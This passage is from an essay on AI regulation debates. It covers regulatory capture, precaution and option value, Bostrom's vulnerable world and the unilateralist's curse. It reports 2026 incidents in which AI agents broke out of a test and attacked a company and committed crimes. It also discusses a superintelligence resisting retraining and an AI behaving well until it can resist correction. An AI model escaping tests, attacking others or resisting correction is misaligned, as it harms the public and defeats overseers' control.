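Cochrane also objects to prior approval because chatbots are a means of communication, which governments like to censor. Stanford HAI quotes his thesis that "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy". He repeated this on a podcast of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, while criticising Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement in which sixteen Nobel laureates and other researchers called for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects. He predicted that a regulator with the power to approve chatbots would start by asking them who won the 2020 election. A broad "safety" licence would give a government an opportunity to ask such political questions, but a test of whether a model helps people make pathogens would give it much less, provided that nobody widened the test later.

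### Rules that outlast the scare

Critics doubt that rules stay narrow or go away. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described a ratchet effect in which government grows during a crisis and then shrinks only part of the way back. Regulation can work similarly. After a scare creates demand for a rule, firms spend money complying with it, officials build careers enforcing it, and companies that have adapted may prefer to keep it. The people who would benefit from repeal would each gain only a little and often don't know it, while a politician who repeals the rule risks blame for the next accident. *Law Proofing the Future* describes reflexive calls for new statutes and agencies in response to technologies from the printing press to generative AI, and cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on the dangers of legislating out of fear.

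In *The negative feedback loop that could ‘doom’ AI*, the economics writer James Pethokoukis cites the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) as an example. This US law, in effect since 1970, requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before approving a project. He writes that the delays it caused were obvious almost immediately, yet half a century later politicians had made only minor changes to it. He describes the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, where construction began in 1967 and finished only in 1979, after the discovery of an endangered fish called the snail darter.

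The dam is a poorer example than it looks. NEPA held up work for a time, but the courts protected the snail darter under a different law, the Endangered Species Act, and Congress then exempted the dam. Legislators can evidently remove a rule once its drawbacks are obvious enough. Cochrane gives more examples when he praises the deregulation of American airlines, trucking and telephones. The ratchet therefore seems to be a tendency that is slow to reverse, rather than a law of politics. It did not hold for the 2023 executive order on AI, which a new president revoked within fifteen months, though a statute with its own agency would be much harder to remove. The argument counts most against permanent rules that legislators pass in a hurry. A law that expires unless they renew it would answer much of the objection.

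### Capture and fixed costs

Regulatory capture can happen without corruption, because a rule with a high fixed cost can favour large firms. Suppose a licence costs $10 million a year in tests, lawyers and reports, whatever the size of the firm. A company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on the licence, and a start-up with $20 million spends half. If the licence drives out small rivals, the large company may gain more from their absence than it spends on compliance.

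Cochrane thinks AI companies have an unusually strong motive to seek such protection. They have spent enormous sums on models that, by his estimate, lose half their value in about six months, and they do not want newcomers to build on their ideas. They also know more about the technology than any official does, so their advice influences regulators, as bankers' advice does in banking.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm a16z, made the best-known version of this argument about AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's comparison to Prohibition, when Baptists supported the ban on alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers profited from it. In Andreessen's version, sincere safety advocates are the Baptists, and executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel are the bootleggers. He expects the bootleggers to get what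 they want. The libertarian magazine *Reason* applied the same comparison to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had called for an agency that could grant and withdraw licences for AI systems.

Adam Thierer has for years collected economists' findings on regulatory capture, though he grants that it does not explain every regulation. His preferred model is American internet policy in the 1990s. Pethokoukis quotes him as saying that the United States has no "Federal Computer Commission" and relies on older, general laws instead. Pethokoukis also reports a prediction by the law professor Eric Goldman that AI regulation will lead to more regulation. Compliance costs will drive out small firms, the survivors will become so powerful that officials feel they must intervene again, and the new rules will drive out more firms.

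The behaviour of AI companies fits this theory only partly. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans from developers of models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, although incumbents should have welcomed it if they wanted protection from small competitors. Andreessen's firm also opposed it, and has a financial interest in light rules because it invests in start-ups that benefit from them. Firms can also use their influence to prevent rules that the public needs.

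*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that safety rules that leave advanced AI to a few organisations would create a danger beyond prices and competition, because large differences in power have historically led to violence and the subjection of whole societies. It recommends open-source models, which anyone can download and change, so that many people can help find and counter threats. But nobody can recall an open model after people have copied it. The essay does support rules for high-risk applications of AI. Capture and concentration are therefore stronger objections to licences and other rules with high fixed costs than to rules that exempt small developers or apply only to dangerous uses.

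### Dean Ball's case for reacting

Dean Ball is an unusual sceptic because he agrees with safety advocates about much of the danger. In a September 2025 interview, whose transcript 80,000 Hours published, he told Wiblin that he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, and that AI's use in bioweapons research was obviously a real threat. He also worried about AI companies growing to $50 trillion in value, and pointed to South Korea, where a few families control much of the economy. He added that not every technological revolution has gone well for people, since the first farmers lived worse than the hunter-gatherers before them.

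He nevertheless thinks a democratic government should mostly react to problems that the public has noticed. Firms and agencies build around the first rules, so early mistakes are hard to undo. Open-source AI, in his example, might prevent a few companies from becoming too powerful, in which case restricting it now would do lasting damage, or it might turn out to be terrible. He says he does not know which, and that governments should therefore take only small steps.

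These steps can still include a good deal of government action. Ball thinks the state is well placed to deal with unlikely catastrophes, which markets and insurance may handle badly. He favours several imperfect barriers against bioweapons. He wants companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and screen the sequences. If they screen only orders above 50 nucleotides, the units of genetic code, an attacker can order pieces of 49 and join them, so intelligence agencies and disease surveillance have to catch some of what gets through. He accepts this gap because a government able to stop every attempt would have to intrude massively on private life.

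Barriers of this kind can be very effective in combination. Three independent barriers that each stop 95% of attempts would let through one attempt in 8,000. But real barriers are unlikely to be independent, since an attacker skilled enough to evade one is more likely to evade the next. How many successful attempts a society can accept also depends on how much damage one would do.

Ball opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but in 2025 supported its successor, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. He changed his mind after seeing what "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, could do. No disaster had occurred, so his idea of reacting can include responding to a new capability before anyone has used it to do harm. He argues against ambitious regulation now, but his approach requires governments to watch the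 technology closely. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) similarly proposes that governments avoid overregulating in the short term but build the ability to regulate competently later.

### Whether governments would make AI more dangerous

Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues that government involvement would increase the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. Most of the harm would fall on foreigners and future generations, who have no vote in the next election. Governments already leave debt and climate damage to their successors, so he expects them to neglect this danger too, but they have strong reasons to develop AI for war, policing and propaganda. He cites nuclear technology as a precedent, because governments raced to build weapons while restricting civilian power, losing much of the technology's benefit while keeping its most dangerous use.

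Tabarrok thinks even successful advocacy can backfire. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Environmentalists got the law they wanted in NEPA, but Tabarrok says it now exempts many oil and gas projects and delays solar and wind farms. He expects permits for AI models to turn out similarly.

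Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum found gaps in this reasoning. David Mathers pointed out that a government can decide separately whether to restrict private companies and whether to build military AI, so leaving the companies alone would not prevent an arms race. He added that because companies were doing the basic research, slowing them would also slow the military. Another commenter, tlevin, replied that Tabarrok had shown only that governments regulate badly by default. To condemn AI regulation by comparing it with NEPA, Tabarrok would have to show that failures like NEPA are more common or more relevant than successes such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol.

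Another commenter, Mjreard, argued that some bad regulation will come whatever safety advocates do, and that their real choice is whether to push for good rules too. For example, Germany's early investment in solar research helped the climate even though its energy policy was poor overall. Tabarrok called this fair, but still argued that the fear advocates create can be used to support worse policies.

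On LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, a reader asked why anyone should trust firms that care only about the next quarter's profit with existential risk. Tabarrok answered that an asset's price reflects its future. A retiring farmer, for example, has a reason not to exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. This argument depends on the buyer bearing the loss, so it does not extend to harm to strangers. Shavell's analysis of liability implies that a firm can lose no more than it owns, so its share price would reflect only a tiny part of a global catastrophe.

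Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, replied that supporters of regulation know how often it fails. He had called regulatory capture the most likely outcome, but he thought a world without AGI regulation was in greater danger. He opposed AI regulation in general but wanted specific rules. At a minimum, developers would have to tell the public what their internal systems can do, to prevent secret AGI projects, and publish their reasons for thinking those systems safe. His most ambitious proposal would confine AGI research to a single United Nations project. He would also welcome a pause, partly because a simple halt would be harder for firms to capture than a complicated rule.

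Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, generally opposed arguments that a terrible remedy is worth trying because the world is even more doomed without it. He argued that people who are sure of disaster may be wrong, and drastic action could then cause a disaster that would not otherwise have happened. He feared that strict regulation could lead to totalitarian rule, or put AI in the hands of governments that are worse than companies at making it do what people intend. Kokotajlo answered that he had only said regulation often goes badly, and that Ngo's objection would also count against operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise.

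The disagreement depends partly on how large one thinks the original risk is. Suppose strict regulation would halve the risk from AI but add six percentage points of risk from tyranny. Someone who puts the AI risk at 80% would expect the total to fall to 46%, while someone who puts it at 10% would expect it to rise to 11%. These numbers are invented, and people dispute even whether regulation would raise or lower the risk of tyranny. Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarianism, wrote that AGI itself makes totalitarian rule more likely, and that he supported a pause partly to gain time to prevent it.

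Tabarrok's account of incentives would apply to almost anything a national government does, but his evidence justifies suspicion only of permit systems and of giving governments more control over AI development. Kokotajlo's reporting rules would not create a permit system or give governments more control, and they would expose some of what governments and companies do in secret.

### Four stories of regulation gone wrong

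*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* consists of four short fictional scenes. The author offers them as patterns rather than forecasts, but would expect more than one to occur if heavy regulation passed.

In the first scene, a company's safety researchers spend their time fixing a new model's slight trouble recognising people with facial tattoos or piercings, because an outdated law requires it. One of them wants to investigate capabilities she thinks are dangerous, and her manager threatens to fire her. In the second, a small group cannot get permission to use computing power for a harmless study of how AI models work internally, while defence contractors get permission easily because officials wrote the forms with such firms in mind.

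Both stories are about poorly designed and administered rules, and an agency could revise its tests or exempt safety research. The author expects this answer and warns that a fix may have the same kind of problem. That seems right, since the officials who wrote the first rule would often write the second, but it doesn't remove the difference between rules that dictate how safety staff spend their time and rules that only require a firm to report what its safety staff find.

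In the third scene, the United States shuts down its AI laboratories out of fear. Some researchers move to India and Australia, China continues its work, and within a few years the same danger returns in countries that care less about safety. This is an argument against a ban by one country, but it has little bearing on an agreement among all the leading ones. Fear of falling behind can also do damage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that governments are dismantling safety oversight because each hopes to gain security by dominating AI, and that national security needs stronger rules instead.

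In the last scene, a law requires a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Useful open-source models disappear, and three AI companies come to produce more than half of everything manufactured in the United States. The scene shows how a licence could strengthen a monopoly, but one might form even without a licence requirement, because few firms can afford the computing needed to train the most capable models.

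### The critics and the events of 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up an officially voluntary testing programme for the most advanced models. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball argued that the programme had already become compulsory licensing in practice, since the government had revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic disputed the danger and objected that officials had shown almost none of their evidence. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) took neither side but complained that there was no neutral way to settle the matter. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball also wrote that every week of delay hurts laboratories, because they must earn back their spending in the few months before competitors catch up.

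The episode supports the critics' fear of arbitrary officials, but also Mjreard's point that the alternative to good regulation may be bad regulation. The government had intervened even without a licensing law, and officials were deciding case by case. Ball's remedy, as SmarterX summarises it, was to regulate laboratories rather than individual models, with government-certified auditors checking each laboratory against its own published safety framework. This went further than the transparency law he had supported a year earlier. The change cannot be explained by the July incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face, because he made the proposal before they happened.

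Dean Ball later appeared to go much further. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI* reports that he suggested in an October lecture that society might restrict knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. He preferred agreements and incentives to direct regulation, which he feared would drive development underground. The account is hostile and may exaggerate. If it is broadly accurate, his views have changed strikingly since he entered the field to defend open-source AI. He also had an interest to declare by then, having told Axios in June that he would lead a team at OpenAI working on policy and internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026).

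The writer Erik Hoel, who had alternated between alarm and scepticism about AI, changed his position more plainly in *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (The Intrinsic Perspective, 2026). He had thought political inaction justifiable while AI's abilities were in doubt. After a summer in which AI solved major mathematical problems and, by his count, committed at least 20 felonies, he called on voters and their representatives to take control from the companies at once. On the Cato podcast, recorded after the economists' statement of 13 July, Cochrane still compared AI to early aircraft and advised dealing with problems if and when they occur.

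New evidence can refute the argument that it is too early to regulate, but it does little to answer fears of capture or abuse of power, and those fears may be more reasonable when the government is frightened. In *Locked Down*, written after the July attack, Anton Leicht expects the American state to take greater control of AI whatever its critics want. He observes that officials often partly reverse their restrictions but usually leave some in place, which is consistent with the ratchet. Leicht accepts that the security risks are real, and he wants protections that distribute some of the new power instead of leaving it all with intelligence agencies and political appointees.

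## The argument for restricting technologies whose harm cannot be undone

The case for experimentation assumes that a failed trial harms only a small part of society and that the survivors learn from it. Both assumptions held for the Comet, the first jet airliner. Two Comets broke up in flight in 1954, killing everyone on board. British investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water, raised and lowered the pressure inside it until it burst, and found that repeated flights had weakened the metal. Aircraft makers in other countries also used the finding, so later jets were safer.

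Many people who want to restrict dangerous technology accept that progress comes from trial and error. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) write that progress has come from tinkering in which mistakes do limited damage. But if one failure can end all further trials, the advantage of running many trials shrinks and eventually becomes a disadvantage.

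### How small risks add up

Suppose each trial has a chance q of ruin, meaning a failure that ends all further trials. A society survives n independent trials with probability (1 − q)^n. If q is one in a thousand, the society has a 90% chance of surviving 100 trials but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000, even though the risk per trial stays the same.

In the earlier Pareto illustration, the expected best result grows roughly as the square root of the number of trials. If ruin leaves society with nothing, the expected benefit is therefore proportional to √n × (1 − q)^n. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives 1/(2n) = −ln(1 − q), which is close to q when q is small. The expected benefit therefore peaks at about 1/(2q) trials, or 500 when q is one in a thousand, and each further trial reduces it.

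This is only an illustration, and it allows a great deal of risk, since a society that ran all 500 trials would have a 39% chance of ruin. The risk looks acceptable because the formula counts only the gains from new trials and leaves out what the society already had. If what the society already had were worth 100 on the same scale, about two and a half times the expected best of 500 trials, the best number of trials would fall to about 60, and running 500 would be worse than running none.

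| Chance of ruin per trial | Best number of trials if ruin destroys only the new gains | Best number if ruin also destroys existing goods worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 460,000 |

The dispute is then largely about q, the chance that a single trial causes irreversible harm. If q is one in a million, even a cautious society can run hundreds of thousands of trials, and critics of regulation are right to worry about anything that prevents them. But if q is one in a hundred, a cautious society should probably stop experimenting after the first trial.

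A good safety record is only limited evidence that q is low. If q were 0.3%, a society would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 trials unharmed, so 1,000 safe trials cannot rule out a risk of that size. The record may be even less informative because only survivors can look back on one. Taleb and colleagues compare inferring safety from such a record to calling Russian roulette safe because the gun did not fire last time.

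They also claim that anyone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined with probability 1. This is true if the risk stays the same, but not if it falls fast enough. If the first trial has a risk of one in a thousand and people learn to halve the risk with each trial, the total risk never exceeds 0.2%, however many trials they run. An optimist about technology can therefore accept the arithmetic and argue that progress will reduce the risk of each trial.

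### Local harm and systemic ruin

Taleb and colleagues would forbid an action that might cause severe global harm until its supporters had shown with near-certainty that it was safe. They would leave other decisions to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

To tell these cases apart, they ask whether the harm can spread and whether a single event can dominate the total. No person weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion. Deaths from heart attacks are like weight, since no single day could account for most of a year's total. Pandemics and financial crises are like wealth. Before 2008, data going back to the 1980s suggested that the economy had become more stable. But banks had also become more dependent on each other, so one failure led to the next.

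By this test, small-scale nuclear power does not need special precaution, because an accident would be serious but local and engineers have studied the risks extensively. Genetically modified crops do need it, because they can spread, cross with wild plants and become part of almost everyone's diet. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops then on sale were riskier for human health than conventional ones. This finding would probably not have changed the crops' classification, because Taleb and colleagues accept only a very long record as evidence that a systemic change is safe. Whoever decides that a harm could be systemic therefore has great power under their rule, since opponents could hardly collect enough evidence in a lifetime to reverse the decision.

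They make a better point when they argue that uncertainty about a danger is a reason for more caution, although sceptics often say that models of the danger are too unreliable to justify action. If a model may be wrong in either direction, the harm could be far worse than predicted, and the chance that it will be milder does not make up for the chance that it will destroy a society. Doubts about climate models are therefore a reason for more caution about emissions. The same reasoning would apply to a new AI system whose abilities its developers could not predict.

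### Sunstein's objection that inaction is risky too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, including precaution. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more coal burning, whose air pollution kills people. A ban on modified crops may leave some people hungrier. A rule against doing anything that might cause grave harm would forbid governments both to regulate these technologies and to leave them alone. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice just some of the risks, partly because they think of nature as benign.

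Taleb and colleagues answer that such critics confuse local harm with global ruin. Air pollution from coal, for instance, does terrible damage without ending civilization. Their reply works against most of Sunstein's examples, but it fails when allowing a technology and banning it could each lead to ruin. Banning advanced AI might leave the world without the means to stop an engineered pandemic, while permitting it might lead to a loss of control over the AI, so a rule against every risk of ruin would forbid both choices.

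They advise removing the source of danger in such cases and not adding new interventions, because interventions have unforeseen effects. It is unclear how this would apply to AI. Not building a dangerous system is clearly a removal, but making every country comply might require a large system of inspection and force, which would be a new intervention.

Sunstein still supports some precaution. In the same book he proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle", under which governments would take special care against the worst outcomes while considering the cost of each measure and the new risks it creates. His objection shows that precaution alone cannot settle a decision, but a government can still conclude that one danger is much greater than the other.

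### Tiny probabilities

Taleb and colleagues measure harm by the amount of destruction and how long it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so they treat its harm as infinite. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can justify any risk of ruin.

This argument leads to contradictory conclusions. In 2008 two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists considered the danger negligible, but nobody could prove that its probability was exactly zero. If we treat the harm as infinite, a chance of one in a trillion trillion is enough to forbid the machine. The same reasoning would also require us to build it, because there is some tiny chance that its discoveries would help to prevent another catastrophe.

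Taleb and colleagues reduce the problem by treating some risks as practically zero, such as those from ordinary natural events that life has survived for more than three billion years. This is sensible, and physicists similarly argued that the collider was safe because cosmic rays had long caused equally energetic collisions without destroying the Earth. But deciding which risks are practically zero requires the judgements of probability that treating the harm as infinite was supposed to make unnecessary.

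Treating extinction as an enormous but finite loss helps only partly. If the future could contain 10^16 lives, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would be worth ten million lives, and almost any precaution would seem justified. Ignoring every probability below some threshold would let a society take thousands of tiny risks that together made a large one. A reasonable compromise is to ask whether there is any evidence for the danger beyond the fact that nobody can rule it out, and whether the precaution might just as easily cause a catastrophe of its own.

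Most people who fear AGI do not rely on tiny probabilities. When AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Respondents may have been badly wrong, since they had no record of such events to base an estimate on. But someone who believes the figure is about 5% can justify caution without assuming infinite harm or counting trillions of future people, just as airlines ground aircraft for much smaller risks.

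### Option value

Option value gives another reason for caution, one that does not depend on infinite harm. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, developed the idea in 1974 for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. An owner who waits a year can still build, but one who builds now cannot bring back the wilderness. This favours waiting, even for someone who does not mind risk, as long as waiting brings information.

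Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being worth +100 and a 10% chance of being worth −500. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so a regulator who had to decide today should allow it. Now suppose that waiting one period would reveal which outcome will occur, and that the delay would reduce all values by 5%. The regulator would release the technology only if it would be worth +100, so waiting has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.9 × 100 = 85.5. If waiting reveals nothing, the regulator faces the same choice one period later, and the delay has reduced its expected value to 38.

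Waiting therefore gains 45.5 if the regulator learns the truth and loses 2 if not, so the regulator should wait if the chance of learning it is more than about 4%. Even an imperfect test, which caught 80% of bad technologies and wrongly rejected 10% of good ones, would make waiting worth about 67.

Waiting is better here because the release cannot be reversed. If people could withdraw the bad technology after losing only 45 instead of 500, releasing it at once would be worth 85.5, the same as waiting. If the loss were smaller still, it would be better to release the technology and see what happened, as critics of regulation recommend for most inventions.

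The calculation also shows a risk of caution, since a regulator who kept waiting without learning anything would lose about half of the technology's value after 14 periods. Some losses from delay are irreversible too, such as the death of a patient who needed the technology. The example also assumes that people can discover the danger without releasing the technology, which Thierer and others doubt.

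### Bostrom's vulnerable world

All these calculations need some estimate of how dangerous future technologies might be. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People have drawn many white balls, which are beneficial inventions, and some grey ones, which are harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one so far by luck, and that they cannot uninvent a technology.

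His main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. But the physicist Leo Szilard could not have known this when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Suppose people could have made a bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and others would soon have made the same discovery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people.

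Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and motives vary enough that a few people would accept their own destruction to destroy others. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is lower than existential catastrophe, so survivors of the first disaster might still learn from it.

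The danger could come from states and ordinary people as well as from murderous individuals. Powerful states might gain by striking first if a new weapon let them destroy an enemy's whole arsenal at once. Millions of ordinary people might each do slight damage that added up to a disaster, as drivers would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide.

Researchers might also cause a disaster by accident. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists working on the atomic bomb, worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and they were right. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. The chance of ruin therefore includes the chance that the experts have made a mistake,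 and that chance may be much larger than the risk they calculate.

Nielsen expects people to eventually discover some "recipes for ruin", his term for such inventions when they are cheap and easy to follow. He suspects that disagreement about them comes partly from professional intuition. Physicists and chemists know how much power ordinary matter can conceal, while economists think more about scarcity. Experts in the relevant field can also be wrong. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen accepts that intuition is not enough to justify a policy, but he points out that it is difficult to ask for more, because anyone who described a recipe in detail would be helping people to follow it.

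### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He rejects halting all technological development because he considers it unrealistic and says it would itself amount to an existential catastrophe. He also doubts that changing people's motives would help much, because one person with a sufficiently powerful weapon could cause mass destruction. Halving the number of people willing to do so might reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%.

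He concludes that general protection would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. As an example of such policing, he imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck and AI watches for suspicious behaviour.

He argues only that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen policing and global governance, a reason that other considerations may outweigh. He does not judge the overall balance, although readers often think he is proposing these measures. He warns that surveillance could protect despots and that a world government under a harmful ideology might never permit experiments with alternatives. Hanson and Thiel fear something very similar.

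His practical suggestions are more modest, and include background checks in some biology laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials, and having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order. He also supports differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. For example, better detection of disease outbreaks should arrive before cheaper methods of making pathogens. This approach requires some ability to predict which technologies will be dangerous, but even rough predictions would help.

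Bostrom also challenges the view that governments should wait until a danger appears. Treaties and monitoring systems take years to set up, while a blogger might explain how to misuse a new discovery within days of its publication. In that case, a government that waited for clear evidence would start too late. But he admits that building a surveillance system in advance, even one that nobody intended to use, would make it easier for a later government to become totalitarian.

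### Tabarrok's case for faster progress

Maxwell Tabarrok answered Bostrom in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that even if the urn contains black balls, faster and broader progress may be the safest policy, because many dangerous technologies have antidotes. For instance, better vaccines and masks can protect people from engineered viruses. If progress is slow, a long time could pass between discovering a threat and discovering its antidote.

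Suppose an urn contains ten inventions, one of which is deadly and one of which is its antidote. If people draw them one at a time at random, there is a 50% chance that they draw the deadly one before the antidote. If they draw five at a time and an antidote from the same batch arrives soon enough, the chance falls to 28%.

A commenter objected that discovering an antidote is not the same as using it. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but Americans outside trials could not get it until December. A critic of the FDA might blame regulators for part of that delay, but factories would still have needed months to make enough doses for everyone. A vaccine also has to reach almost everybody to stop a pathogen that can start spreading from one place. Tabarrok replied that the relative cost matters most, so a sufficiently cheap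 vaccine could still defeat a cheap virus. His reply is reasonable for pathogens, but the idea that every black ball has such an antidote is a guess. Nielsen thinks some recipes for ruin may have no defence.

Tabarrok's own figures show how faster invention can increase the danger. If people have made a billion inventions so far and had an even chance of surviving them all, the risk per invention is about 7 in 10 billion. He estimated that in 200 years people might make three billion inventions a year. If the risk per invention stayed the same, they would then have about a 12% chance of surviving one year. This is not a forecast because, as he noted, two more centuries without a catastrophe would justify a lower estimate of the risk.

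Tabarrok also argued that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophe. Governments have committed many of history's largest massacres against their own citizens. A world government that wanted to prevent rebellion would have reasons to suppress useful inventions and develop dangerous weapons. This objection is strong against such a state but weaker against Bostrom's practical suggestions. Tabarrok accepted that more moderate international policing of dangerous technologies might reduce some risks.

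Tabarrok's essay originally said that, according to Bostrom, even a small credence in the hypothesis required continuous surveillance of everyone on Earth. A commenter corrected this, pointing out that Bostrom's reason for surveillance is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and that he discusses the drawbacks. Tabarrok conceded that his language had been "a little sloppy", but maintained that Bostrom's list of policy implications reads like a recommendation. Bostrom does write in that list that only worldwide real-time surveillance would give civilization a general defence against easily made weapons of mass destruction, but someone can believe this and still think the drawbacks outweigh the protection.

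### When one developer can decide for everyone

A dangerous technology may come into use even if most of the people able to release it recognize the danger. Suppose five developers could each release a harmful system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With 20 developers, the chance is 88%.

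Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can happen even if every developer cares only about the common good and their judgements are unbiased on average. The most optimistic person decides for everybody, and that person has probably overestimated the benefits. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, thought a few would do little harm and imported some to hunt. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

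Developers can reduce the problem by sharing their evidence, or by considering what it would mean if only they wanted to go ahead. They can also agree to follow a majority vote. With five developers and the same 10% error rate, a majority would wrongly approve the harmful system less than 1% of the time. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended some genetic engineering experiments until they could meet and agree on guidelines.

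The calculation assumes that the developers make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed test, they would tend to be wrong together, and adding developers would increase the risk much less. Voting would also offer less protection, since a majority could share the error.

The reverse problem supports the critics of regulation. If five regulators must all approve a beneficial technology and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, they will block it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues analyze both problems the same way and give UN Security Council vetoes as an example of this one. A rule that lets anyone stop a project is therefore no more neutral than one that lets anyone start it, and which is worse depends on whether the technology's harm would be irreversible.

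Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history may favour people who acted alone. Many important advances came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed, and a vote might have stopped them. A forum post titled *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against the principle of deferring to the group. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful dissidents may simply be easier to remember. They add that past societies were often too hostile to independent thought, so excessive individual action may have offset that bias, whereas modern science rewards originality. Even if history does favour people who acted alone, most of those dissidents were not risking everyone's survival.

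### One try with superintelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that the harm from superintelligence could not be undone. Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and training may produce goals nobody intended. While a system is weak, its developers can notice a fault and retrain it. A superintelligence whose goals conflicted with human survival would have a reason to prevent retraining, and would probably be able to. Methods that developers tested on weaker systems therefore have to work the first time on one that could kill everyone.

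Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but after launch they can seldom repair a serious fault. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer in 1993, days before it was due to enter orbit, and never regained contact. A superintelligence could also look for weaknesses in its developers' precautions, as a hacker does.

Having only one try does not by itself make failure likely. The first attempt to land people on the Moon succeeded, partly because an earlier crew had rehearsed almost every stage of the mission under the same physical laws. Tests on weaker AI may reveal less about superintelligence, because an AI that understood its situation might behave well until it was strong enough to resist correction. If tests could detect this, developers would have more than one chance to learn, but otherwise even a long record of good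 behaviour would be weak evidence of safety.

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that failure is almost certain with present methods, and they call for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. Someone who agrees that there would be only one try, but puts the chance of failure at 5% or expects that chance to fall quickly as research improves, might prefer a delay to a ban. Competition between companies would not give humanity more tries, because a fatal mistake by any one company would leave nobody to learn from it.

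## How effective altruists divide over AGI

Effective altruists look for problems that are large, neglected and solvable. This has led them to pay for malaria vaccine trials, campaigns for farm animals and research on the dangers of AI. On most subjects other than AI, the movement's largest funder agrees with the critics of regulation. The movement's own critics often describe it as hostile to technology because some effective altruists want to halt AI development.

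### Faster growth and safer AI from one funder

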